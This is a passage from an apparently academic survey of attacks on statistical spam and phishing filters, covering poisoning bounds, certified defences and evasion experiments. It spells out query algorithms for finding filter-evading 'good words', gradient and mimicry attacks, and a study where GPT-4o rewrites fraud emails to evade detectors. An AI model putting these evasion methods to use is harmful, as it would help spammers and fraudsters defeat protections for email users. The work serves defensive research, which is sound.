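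None of the models includes a test of whether the altered message keeps its meaning. They count it as spam because the original was spam, and they use the penalty for each edit as a proxy for damage to the sales pitch. The sorting rule would delete "cheap" and "mortgage" from a mortgage advertisement and count the result as a successful evasion with two changes. Forbidding such edits can only raise the minimum number of changes. Tricks outside the model, such as misspelling a word so that it drops out of the count or moving the pitch into an image, can lower it. The calculated minimum is therefore exact for the filter's arithmetic but could be too high or too low for an actual spammer.

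## Mathematical analysis of poisoning

The analysis of evasion mostly treated the training data as fixed. The analysis of poisoning aims to determine how far a given number of planted training examples can shift a classifier, and whether a defender can put an upper bound on the damage without considering every possible attack.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Suppose a filter's owner has n clean training examples and an attacker can add up to εn more, so that ε is the poisoning rate as a share of the clean set. The attacker looks for the set P that will

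maximise the error of w(P) on future messages,

where w(P) stands for the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean examples and P together. This is a bilevel problem: the attacker can't score a candidate P without first solving the learner's own problem for it.

For naive Bayes, the inner problem only requires counting. The best message to plant is a copy of the target, because it raises the spam counts of all the target's words at once. In the four-word filter, 50 planted messages were enough to block the legitimate message "cheap meeting attached", but ten copies of that message are also enough, and nine are not. After ten copies, the three words' shares of spam are 70/110, 13/110 and 14/110. Their product is 0.0096, just above the 0.009 for ham, so with equal priors the filter blocks the message.

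The most damaging set of poison examples is harder to find for a support vector machine than for naive Bayes. One new example can change which messages are support vectors and so move every weight, and two examples that are harmless separately may do harm together. The error after retraining is not a convex function of the planted examples, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. The search space is also very large, since a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ different bags of words for each planted example. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls the exact problem intractable in general. Attackers therefore use heuristics, such as following gradients to build poison points, and the failure of one heuristic does not prove that others will fail.

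Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, proved that under mild conditions the best attack can always use its whole budget, because an attacker can pad a smaller attack with ordinary examples and keep the proportions the same. So if a heuristic attack does less damage at 5% poison than at 3%, it was not the best attack at 5%.

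### A limit for every learner

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li set a limit on how much poisoning any learner can tolerate. In their model, a learner requests examples of each class, and each example has probability β of coming from an adversary. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no learner, however much data or computing time it has, can guarantee an error rate below e in both classes unless β < e/(1 + e).

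The proof builds two cases that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose "mortgage" always indicates spam and "meeting" always indicates ham, and only "cheap" and "attached" are uncertain. In the first case, "cheap" makes up 10% of spam and "attached" 10% of ham. In the second, the two words are swapped. The classifier's owner collects 100 clean spam messages, and the attacker adds ten more.

| Filed as spam | World 1 | World 2 |
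|---|---|---|
| "mortgage" | 90 clean | 90 clean |
| "cheap" | 10 clean | 10 planted |
| "attached" | 10 planted | 10 clean |

The attacker does the same on the ham side. The two training sets are then identical, so any learner produces the same filter in both worlds, and that filter misclassifies 10% of a class in at least one of them. The planted messages make up 10 of every 110 messages in the full set, or 9.1%, which is e/(1 + e) for an error e of 10%. As a share of the clean set, the limit is e.

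This worst case requires that a tenth of each class could plausibly be either spam or legitimate, and that the attacker can get messages mislabeled in both directions. The error on a particular dataset can therefore be far below the limit, and on some datasets it is. But nobody can guarantee a lower error without assumptions about the data, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the adversary's share of the data as essentially a lower bound on the error. Random label errors are far less damaging. If each label flips by chance with the same probability, many efficient learners can be adapted to reach any accuracy at any flip rate below one half.

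Support vector machines face a tighter limit than the general one. Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, proved that a learner that minimises a convex surrogate for the error rate, such as the hinge loss, cannot tolerate a malicious noise rate above the order of e × γ, where e is the target error and γ is the margin. For a target error of 10% and a margin of 0.1, that is on the order of 1%, compared with 9% under the general limit. Because such a loss is unbounded, planted examples can have a disproportionate influence on the classifier.

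*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) proves that hinge-loss training has negligible error on clean data even when an adversary mislabels a constant fraction of the examples. The result requires a modest margin and classes that spread about equally in all directions, with a single peak and thin tails. Word counts don't fit this description, because a few words are common and most are rare. Talwar's adversary also changes only labels and can't write new messages. Other theoretical work changes the learner, for instance by reweighting the hinge loss. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) analyses that approach. These results are theorems about data that meet stated conditions, not measurements on text.

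### A ceiling for one dataset

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang showed how to compute an approximate upper limit on the damage an attacker could do to a particular classifier, given its training data and outlier filter. They assume the attacker knows the defence and all the clean data, and can add examples but not change existing ones.

The damage from poisoning has no general upper bound if the attacker can add any example, because in some cases one extreme example can move the model arbitrarily far. The defender therefore discards every training example outside a *feasible set* F and trains on the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues combine two rules. The sphere rule drops an example that lies too far from the centre of its labelled class, and the slab rule drops one that lies too far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres. Their main experiments use the true centres, which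 no real defender knows, so if attacks succeed against this idealised filter, a real one is unlikely to offer much protection.

The owner cares about the loss on future messages. With enough data and sensible regularisation, it is close to the average loss on the clean training examples. The hinge loss is never negative, so adding in the losses on the poisoned examples can only raise the total:

future loss ≈ clean loss ≤ clean loss + poison loss

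Training minimises the right-hand side, as long as the outlier filter didn't throw away clean data that mattered. This step changes the nature of the problem. Before it, the attacker was raising one quantity while the learner lowered another. Now both act on the same total, in opposite directions, and the worst case is

M = max over P in F, of min over w, of (clean loss + poison loss)/n

Next, swap the maximum and the minimum. In M the attacker commits first and the learner replies. If the learner has to commit first, the attacker can tailor the poison to the weights, which can only be worse for the learner, so the swapped version is an upper bound on M. It is also much easier to solve. Against fixed weights the poisoned examples no longer interact, and the attacker's best choice is εn copies of whichever feasible example has the highest loss. For any weights w, then,

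M ≤ U(w) = average clean loss + ε × (highest loss of any feasible example)

Suppose some set of weights has an average clean loss of 0.10, and the worst example that passes the outlier filter has a loss of 4. At 3% poison, U is 0.10 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.22. A misclassified message has a loss of at least 1, so no attack of that size can push the error above 22%, if the approximations hold. Other weights may give a smaller upper bound, and because U is convex, a computer can search for the smallest.

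The search also produces an attack. In each round, the algorithm finds the feasible example with the highest loss under the current weights, adds it to a list, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and that example. After εn rounds, the list is a poisoned dataset of the permitted size. The loss from training on it is a lower bound on M, and the lowest U found during the search is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is at most the learner's average regret, which is how much worse its weights did on average than the best fixed weights in hindsight. This regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

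The ceiling depends on the two approximations. The first, that training and test losses agree, fails if the classifier overfits. The second, that the outlier filter does little harm to the clean data, is somewhat doubtful because Steinhardt and colleagues' example thresholds discard 30% of that data. The calculation also requires the clean data, so a designer can use it to compare defences but not to certify a filter whose training mail an attacker may already have poisoned.

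### Resilient images and fragile text

Steinhardt and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and photographs of dogs from those of fish. With the idealised filter in place, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4% on either task, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean set. The certified upper bounds on error were also low, at 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs.

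The method was then tested on two text collections with bag-of-words features: 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus, with 5,166 distinct words, and 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, with 89,527 distinct words. On IMDB, adding 750 poisoned reviews, equal to 3% of the clean set, raised the test error from 12% to 23%. All the poisoned reviews had to pass the idealised filter. Inserting copies of real reviews with the opposite label had little effect.

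The certificates were much less informative for text. Word counts must be whole numbers, so finding the worst poisoned example is an integer optimization problem. Steinhardt and colleagues computed the upper bound on harm by allowing fractional word counts and built the attack by rounding them, and the two results were far apart. The IMDB result is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case harm. The poisoned reviews are also only bags of words, which may not correspond to any readable review. The researchers suggest screening text with a language model as a possible further defence.

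The defence is weaker when the defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. The image classifiers remained certifiably safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs. The poisoned points pull the estimated centre of their class towards themselves, which rotates the slab until points far outside the original region pass the filter. Researchers have since built attacks specifically to pass realistic filters.

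### Why some data are easier to poison

Steinhardt and colleagues attributed IMDB's vulnerability to its many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room without separating the classes further. Suya and colleagues formalized this idea, starting with a one-dimensional case they could solve exactly. The two classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the classifier consists of a threshold and a choice of which side is positive. The attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u. The best attack places all its points at −u and u, each labeled with the class that belongs on the opposite side.

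The attack then either flips the classifier's direction or only shifts its threshold. Suppose the class averages are −1 and +1, the standard deviation is 1 and the poison equals 3% of the clean set. By the formula, an attacker who can reach about 53 units from the centre flips the direction, and the error jumps from 16% to 84%. With a limit of 50 units, only the threshold shifts, and the error rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With averages of −2 and +2, the attacker needs to reach about 96 units to flip the direction. Well-separated, compact classes are therefore harder to poison, and a wider permitted range makes poisoning easier.

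For real data with many features, Suya and colleagues measured the same three quantities along the clean classifier's weight vector: the distance between the class averages, the spread within the classes, and the width of the region that poison may occupy. They proved that for margin-based losses such as the hinge loss, the error after the best attack is at most the clean loss plus ε times the loss at that width. This bound is Steinhardt and colleagues' U(w) evaluated at the clean classifier's weights.

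They then ran four published attacks against undefended linear support vector machines on several benchmark datasets, of which only Enron is text. The poisoned data amounted to 3% of the clean set. The table gives the result of the strongest attack.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of permitted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
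| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much damage poisoning will do. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages nearest the decision boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the attack did slightly more damage than before. On the census data, the clean error was 21.5%, and poisoning barely raised it. Results for logistic regression were similar, with the error on Enron rising by 33.1 percentage points.

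In the one-dimensional example, the classifier flips when the gap between the class averages is about 2% of the width of the permitted region. Enron, at 1%, is the only collection in the table with a smaller ratio. The comparison is loose. A real support vector machine can also shrink its weights, a case that Suya and colleagues leave open, and the Enron filter reached about 35% error rather than fully reversing.

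The sphere and slab rules narrowed the attacker's room and increased Enron's last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, above the 0.05 for the undefended dogs and fish data. The attack still raised the spam filter's error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The rules left the separation relative to spread at 1.18, which suggests that the overlap between spam and ham matters at least as much as the attacker's room.

Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation here. Their theorem connecting the ideal attack to finite datasets also assumes that the error changes smoothly with the weights. That assumption fails when every feature is the presence or absence of a word. A small rise in the table means only that four attacks failed. The evidence that text is especially vulnerable comes from two collections, Enron and IMDB, though both support this conclusion.

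### Guarantees for a single message

A prediction-level certificate guarantees that the classifier's label for one chosen message will stay the same under up to a stated number of changes to the training data. Average error does not show whether the label for a particular message is safe from such changes.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can only flip training labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. They define the robustness of a target input's classification as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the label the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

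Their construction translates easily into messages. Take a filter with b = 0. The messages "cheap", "mortgage" and "watch" are ham, and there are three spam messages, each with two of those words plus "offer". The attacker wants the message "offer" to pass, so "offer" needs a negative weight. Each spam message then needs a positive weight on at least one of its other two words, which the attacker can get by relabelling that word's own message as spam. Relabelling the longer message instead is never cheaper. Every pair of words shares a message, so two flips are necessary. With many words and arbitrary pairings, the attacker has to find the smallest set of words that touches every pair, which is the vertex cover problem, long known to be NP-complete. (The construction depends on b = 0. With b = −2 and every weight equal to 1, the filter fits all six labels and passes "offer" without any flips.)

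Gupta and colleagues bound the minimum number of label flips needed for a successful attack rather than computing it exactly. For a lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results, since any successful set of flips must also succeed within each part. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train an ordinary classifier and count the original examples it misclassifies.

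The tests on text included film reviews, tweets and hate speech, and used both bag-of-words features and features from a neural network. The lower and upper bounds are far apart. For 6,920 film-review sentences in bag-of-words form, the average lower bound was about 1 flip and the average upper bound was 1,758. For 11,678 student essays, the figures were 0 and 496.

The definition also makes predictions look safer than they are. If no linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly, its count of flips includes ordinary training errors, which the attacker doesn't need to cause. A support vector machine tolerates such errors and may change its prediction after far fewer flips. On the film reviews, an earlier method with access to the victim's model needed 67 flips on average, though it produced the desired prediction only 61% of the time. The lower bound therefore does not certify the robustness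 of a support vector machine trained in the usual way.

A defender can obtain a certificate against poisoning by changing how the classifier is trained. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), builds on *partition aggregation*, in which the defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A flipped label lies in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 160 of 250 classifiers vote spam and 90 vote ham, with ties going to spam, an attacker must change 36 votes to reverse the verdict, so the verdict is safe against up to 35 flipped labels. The argument works for any base classifier, including naive Bayes. It also covers added messages if each message is assigned to a part based only on its own content.

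This count assumes the worst case, in which a single flip is enough to change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead compute how many flips each classifier actually needs, and from these the fewest flips that can overturn the majority. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2 and each takes 20 flips to change. The plain count certifies the prediction against 3 flips. But an attacker must change four votes, which takes 80 flips, so the prediction is safe against 79.

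The hard part of the analysis is calculating how much each training message contributes to the score, but this is easy for a support vector machine with a very small C. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that if C is small enough, every training message's coefficient α equals its maximum, C, whatever the labels are. The score is then a sum of similarities between the target and the training messages, each with the sign of its label. Sorting these contributions and flipping the labels of the largest ones supporting the current verdict first gives the fewest flips that change it.

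The four-word filter can be treated this way, with b left out. Any C up to 1/201 is small enough, and each word's weight is the number of spam messages that contain it minus the number of ham messages that do, multiplied by C. That gives 55C for "cheap" and 36C for "mortgage", so "cheap mortgage" scores 91C. Relabelling a spam message that contains both words lowers the score by 4C. If 24 spam messages contain both, as the independence assumption predicts, the minimum number of flips that changes the classification is 23.

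Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested their certificates only on images, with kernels that approximate very wide neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the certificates for a single support vector machine trained on all the data still covered some images when 1,000 training labels (2%) were flipped, while an earlier partition method certified none beyond 500. A small C reduces accuracy somewhat. They found this loss acceptable on images, but it may not be for text, where a rare word can decide the classification.

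*Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang et al., 2023) gives an exact robustness test for a slightly different problem from poisoning, in which some entries in the training table are missing. A prediction is certifiably robust if it stays the same however the missing entries are filled in. Checking this takes little more than scoring each class in two extreme cases, one in which every missing entry matches the input being classified and one in which none does. If one class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest, the prediction is robust. The check takes about as long as training the classifier.

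They also found the fewest entries an attacker must blank out to make one prediction unsafe. An optimal greedy attack changes entries only in the winning class or only in its rival, always choosing the feature with the smallest matching count. In the four-word filter, scored with absent words and without smoothing, the smallest attack on "cheap mortgage" blanks the entry for "mortgage" in all 40 spam messages that contain it. Attacking the ham messages instead would take 152 changes. The attack works only because it reduces a count to zero. With add-one smoothing, the odds after the same 40 changes would still be 5.7 to 1 in favour of spam.

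Attacking several predictions at once is harder, because blanking out one entry can affect every target that shares its value. Bian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete when the table has at least three features. They ran their experiments on ten tables of categorical and numerical data, on subjects such as heart disease, wine quality and credit cards, but not on text. The attack is also a poor fit for spam filtering, since a spammer can send a filter new messages but usually can't blank out words in messages it has already stored.

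## Experiments that simulate evasion

Anyone who knows the weights of a linear filter can work out the fewest words needed to disguise a message. That number depends on the weights the filter learns from real mail, which only an experiment can measure. Researchers train a classifier on real messages, alter spam or phishing as an attacker might, and count how much more gets through. Each result applies to one collection of messages and one simulated attacker, and real spammers may make less effort or find better methods.

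### Random words and common words

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tried the simplest padding attack on two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They took 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections, then trained SpamBayes on all of them and CRM114 only on those it got wrong, as its documentation recommends. The spam to disguise was one short advertisement for anti-spyware software, with a line of text and a link. They added between 10 and 400 words to it, drawn at random either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words without the spammy ones, and made 1,000 versions for each number of added words.

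CRM114 classified every version as spam. SpamBayes, which can return "spam", "ham" or "unsure", did much worse. The table gives its results per 1,000 versions, and it classified the remainder in each case as spam.

| Words added | Dictionary words: unsure | Dictionary words: ham | Common words: unsure | Common words: ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
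| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

Wittel and Wu estimated that the attack needed about a quarter as many common words as dictionary words. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, and with 100 common words added, the filter still classified 735 of the 1,000 versions as ham. One extra training message can make the advertisement's own few words count more toward spam, but the common words still count as much toward ham as before.

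Against CRM114, adding common words raised the typical spam score. Wittel and Wu suspect that some of the random sequences resembled ones that CRM114 had learned to associate with spam. The experiment can't show whether CRM114's design or its different training protected it, and a single advertisement is weak evidence about spam in general. Wittel and Wu called for a larger test.

### Good words without access to the filter

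Lowd and Meek ran a much larger experiment. They trained naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on the 500,000 Hotmail messages mentioned earlier and tested them on another 10,000, which different users received in the first week of May 2004. Each filter had just under 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject line and body plus some details from the headers. They set the thresholds so that both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Users would not accept that rate, but some of it was an artefact of users mislabelling mail or disagreeing about what counts as spam. In a brief trial with a 5% false positive rate, the filters were more vulnerable to good words, probably because blocked spam exceeds a higher threshold by a smaller margin.

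To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled each one's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding good words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam past the filter. On this scale, the strongest good feature weighed −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, nearly two thirds of the total needed.

Their passive attacker can't query the filter and has to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words, the crudest guess, made mail look more like spam. The average dictionary word had a slightly positive weight in both filters, so 132 random words would have doubled the median blocked spam's margin above the naive Bayes threshold. Spammers had been adding random words to their messages for some time, and the filters had learned from it. Wittel and Wu, by contrast, found that spam could get past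 SpamBayes with enough dictionary words. They knew that an earlier test by John Graham-Cumming had also found random words useless, and they suggested that the results differed because of the training mail or scoring.

A better guess is to use frequent words from ordinary English. Lowd and Meek took word counts from Reuters news stories, from written and spoken British English, and from 1992 messages on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. An even better method is to rank words by their frequency in ordinary English relative to their frequency in spam, which is easy to collect. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

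| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maximum entropy | Frequency ratio, naive Bayes | Frequency ratio, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

These word counts are calculated from the average weight of the words on each list, and some exceed the length of the list (at most 1,000 words). Adding frequent words is hardly a practical attack, since few spammers would want to add a thousand words to a message. Choosing words by frequency ratio is practical, and it works best against naive Bayes because the ratio is nearly the same quantity that naive Bayes computes for its weights.

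### Finding good words by testing

An attacker with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones arrive. The query procedure with a proven guarantee, described earlier, disguises a single message cheaply. For this experiment Lowd and Meek wanted a list of words that a spammer could reuse on any message. Both of their algorithms begin by looking for two nearly identical messages on either side of the threshold:

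1. Take a legitimate message that passes and a spam message that the filter blocks.
2. Remove from the legitimate message, one at a time, the words that don't occur in the spam.
3. Add the missing words of the spam, one at a time.
4. Stop as soon as the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by one word, and one is just blocked while the other just passes.

The first algorithm, First-N, tests each dictionary word in turn by adding it to the barely blocked message. If the message passes the filter, the word is good. The search ends once it has found N good words.

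In the four-word filter, suppose the attacker starts from "meeting attached" and "cheap mortgage". Removing both words of the first message leaves an empty message, which scores 0 and passes. Adding "cheap" raises the score to +2.48, and the filter blocks the message. Adding "meeting" to "cheap" lowers the score to −0.22, so "meeting" goes on the list. Adding "attached" instead lowers it only to +0.18, so the search misses "attached", which is also a good word. This happens because the just-blocked message scores far above the threshold. With thousands of features, the gap is usually much smaller. Lowd and Meek say that outright failure is rare in practice, and an attacker who runs into it can start again from another pair.

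The second algorithm, Best-N, looks for the strongest good words:

1. List the good words as before, and list spammy words by adding each dictionary word to the just-passed message and noting which ones get it blocked.
2. Add one spammy word to the just-blocked message, and then try each good word with it. The good words that still get the message through outweigh the spammy one.
3. If these words, together with any already chosen, number fewer than N, choose them all and go on searching among the lighter ones. Otherwise discard the lighter ones.
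4. Repeat with another spammy word. Stop when N words are left, or when ten spammy words in a row bring no progress, and then fill the list with good words at random.

Lowd and Meek ran each algorithm 100 times against each filter. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
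|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter is slightly harder to fool than the other filter without queries but much easier with them, because the search finds the few words to which the filter gives very large weights. Whether 60,000 queries are worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek estimate that a spammer with 10 million messages to deliver could reasonably send 100,000 test messages, while 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

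Lowd and Meek also padded actual test spam, adding words at random from a list of 1,000 until each message passed or had gained 100 words. With the First-N list, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before, and with the Best-N list 87% less. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either list. Retraining on padded spam restored both filters. Padding leaves the sales pitch unchanged, so the message keeps its meaning, though a reader has to find the pitch among the added words. Lowd and Meek note that a spammer could also hide the word list in plausible prose by searching the internet for paragraphs rich in good words.

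Maximum entropy, or logistic regression, is closely related to the support vector machine. It maximises the probability of the training labels, so every message has some influence on its weights, whereas messages safely beyond the margin have no influence on a support vector machine's. The figures of 149, 20 and 9 words therefore suggest how a linear support vector machine might fare but don't measure it. The effect of stronger regularisation probably does carry over. When Lowd and Meek penalised large weights more heavily, each attack on the maximum entropy filter needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter remained easier to fool than naive Bayes.

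### Following the gradient

A support vector machine with a kernel has no fixed weight per word, so there's no list of good words to find. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, devised an attack that works on linear and kernel machines alike. It relies on the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature grows. The attack runs as follows:

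1. Start from the malicious example, written as a list of feature values.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the result is further from the original than a fixed limit allows, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w at every point. If features change only in whole steps, the attacker raises the feature with the most negative weight to its cap, then moves to the next most negative, much like the sorting rule for a known linear filter.

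For a kernel machine, the score is Σ αy k(x, xᵢ) + b, summed over the support vectors xᵢ, so the gradient is the same sum with each kernel replaced by its own gradient. For the Gaussian kernel k = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), that gradient is −2γk(x − xᵢ). Each step therefore moves the message towards nearby legitimate support vectors and away from nearby malicious ones. Distant support vectors have little effect because k shrinks quickly with distance.

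That last property can strand the attacker. Far from all the training data every k is close to zero, the score is flat, and there's no slope to follow. If the flat region happens to lie on the blocked side, the attack fails. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term and minimise

score(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n examples that count as legitimate, h sets how far each one's influence reaches, and λ sets how much the term matters. The sum is large where legitimate examples are dense, so the attack drifts towards ordinary-looking inputs. They call this the mimicry component. It makes the path to the boundary longer but less likely to end in a dead end.

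None of the tests used text. In the first, a linear support vector machine told handwritten 3s from 7s. Without mimicry, the altered 3 fooled the classifier but didn't look much like a 7. With mimicry, it looked like a blend of the two digits.

The second test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, represented by how often each of roughly 100 structural keywords occurs. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Biggio and colleagues report in their 2014 chapter that, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords let malicious files evade the linear SVM almost every time, whatever the value of C. Evading the SVM with a Gaussian kernel took more added keywords. Mimicry slowed the attack on the linear SVM, but it made the attack on the Gaussian SVM considerably more successful when the attacker knew the classifier exactly.

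Adding keywords to a PDF resembles padding an email, but it is easier for the attacker because a PDF reader never displays the extra keywords, so they don't make the file less persuasive. The PDFs also have only 100 features, compared with 290,000 for the emails. These differences make the kernel's advantage on PDFs weak evidence for the design of spam filters. More relevant evidence comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues, described in the literature review of Hotoğlu, Sen and Can's *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025). Cheng and colleagues ran a gradient attack on support vector machines, logistic regression and other classifiers, using collections that included Enron and Ling-Spam email. They then edited the emails to approximate the altered feature values, and the classifiers' accuracy fell significantly.

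### Attacks through a surrogate

The gradient attack needs the classifier's score, which most attackers can't see. Biggio and colleagues therefore also ran it on a surrogate of the same type, trained on labels assigned by the target classifier. In the PDF test, the surrogate was trained on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and evasion was only slightly less successful than with full knowledge. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels worked about as well, because the target classified nearly all of them correctly.

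An attack transfers if it works on one classifier and also works on another. Transfer was easy in the PDF experiment because the attacker had the right type of classifier and the right features. Lowd and Meek's frequency-ratio lists are a harder case. They amount to a surrogate naive Bayes filter built from public text. The Reuters version transferred well to the real naive Bayes filter (112 words) but poorly to maximum entropy (735 words), even though both filters were trained on the same mail.

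An attack designed for one classifier sometimes works against others. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues chose sensitive words to add to messages to fool a naive Bayes spam filter. Adding even one word significantly reduced the filter's detection rate, and the same messages also disrupted logistic regression, decision trees and a linear support vector machine.

Transfer between word-count classifiers and neural networks is less predictable. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found transfer to be lopsided, so that examples that fool model A may not fool model B even though B's examples fool A. According to that research, transfer depends most on how each model splits text into units. A bag-of-words classifier counts whole words, while neural models like BERT break unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. A test that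 gives both classifiers the same ready-made examples therefore measures transfer, and it can make either one look safer than it would be against an attacker who targeted it.

### Phishing rewritten by a language model

Few modern studies test naive Bayes or support vector machines. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain that some attacks need parts that only neural networks have, and that researchers tend to assume simple classifiers have plenty of adversarial examples anyway. They also divide every attack into four components: a goal, a set of permitted edits, a method of searching among them, and constraints such as keeping the meaning. A fair comparison of two classifiers needs the same edits and constraints for both, and a search that suits each equally well.

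In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared naive Bayes, a support vector machine and logistic regression, all with TF-IDF features, with five large language models as fraud detectors. They tested all eight on the same 800 emails, half legitimate and half advance-fee fraud. The three classical models were trained on 1,500 other emails. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the five language models, also rewrote each fraudulent email to get past filters, first with instructions alone and then with three worked examples. The table gives the number of fraudulent emails, out of 400, that each detector missed.

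| Detector | Original emails | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 12 | 51 | 64 |
| Support vector machine | 10 | 57 | 82 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 65 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28 | 35 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 19 | 33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 34 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 46 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 76 | 89 |

(The paper's tables file caught phishing under "true negatives", so its printed recall is not the share of phishing caught. The counts above come from the rows themselves, which add up to 400 fraudulent emails each.)

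Rewriting with examples lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for naive Bayes, 8.25 for logistic regression and 9.0 for the support vector machine, and by between 3.4 and 9.4 for the language models. Accuracy understates the damage because half of the test emails were legitimate and unchanged. The classical models did worse than the best language models, but naive Bayes matched GPT-3.5, and Gemini 1.5 missed more than any of the three classical models. Much stronger models have since replaced all five language models, so the gap may be wider now.

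On a second collection of 1,200 shorter emails, rewriting with examples raised the number of missed phishing emails, out of 600, from 33 to 182 for naive Bayes, from 45 to 179 for the support vector machine, and from 11 to 117 for Gmail's spam filter.

It's doubtful whether the rewritten emails preserve the original fraud. Afane and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the topic and ask for the same information, but to leave out urgency, deadlines and any mention of money. Those instructions suit a fake request to upgrade a mailbox, but in advance-fee fraud the promised fortune is the bait, and an email without it is a different and perhaps weaker swindle. They argue that a calmer tone makes recipients less suspicious, but they didn't test the emails on anyone.

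All eight detectors received the same rewritten emails, which were not tuned to any particular detector. However, the instructions for rewriting banned words such as "urgent", which word-count filters rely on. An attacker who tailored the emails to GPT-4o might have fooled it more often.

*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) reports few-shot losses for naive Bayes, logistic regression, the support vector machine and GPT-4 that match those of Afane and colleagues to two decimal places, so its few-shot figures are not a second measurement.

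### Altered characters in text messages

Character edits affect word-count classifiers much more severely. If a spammer writes "ch3ap m0rtgage", neither word is in the four-word filter's vocabulary, and the message scores 0 instead of +4.79. If the filter also scores absent words, the total is −0.30. The message passes in both cases, even though the spammer added no good words.

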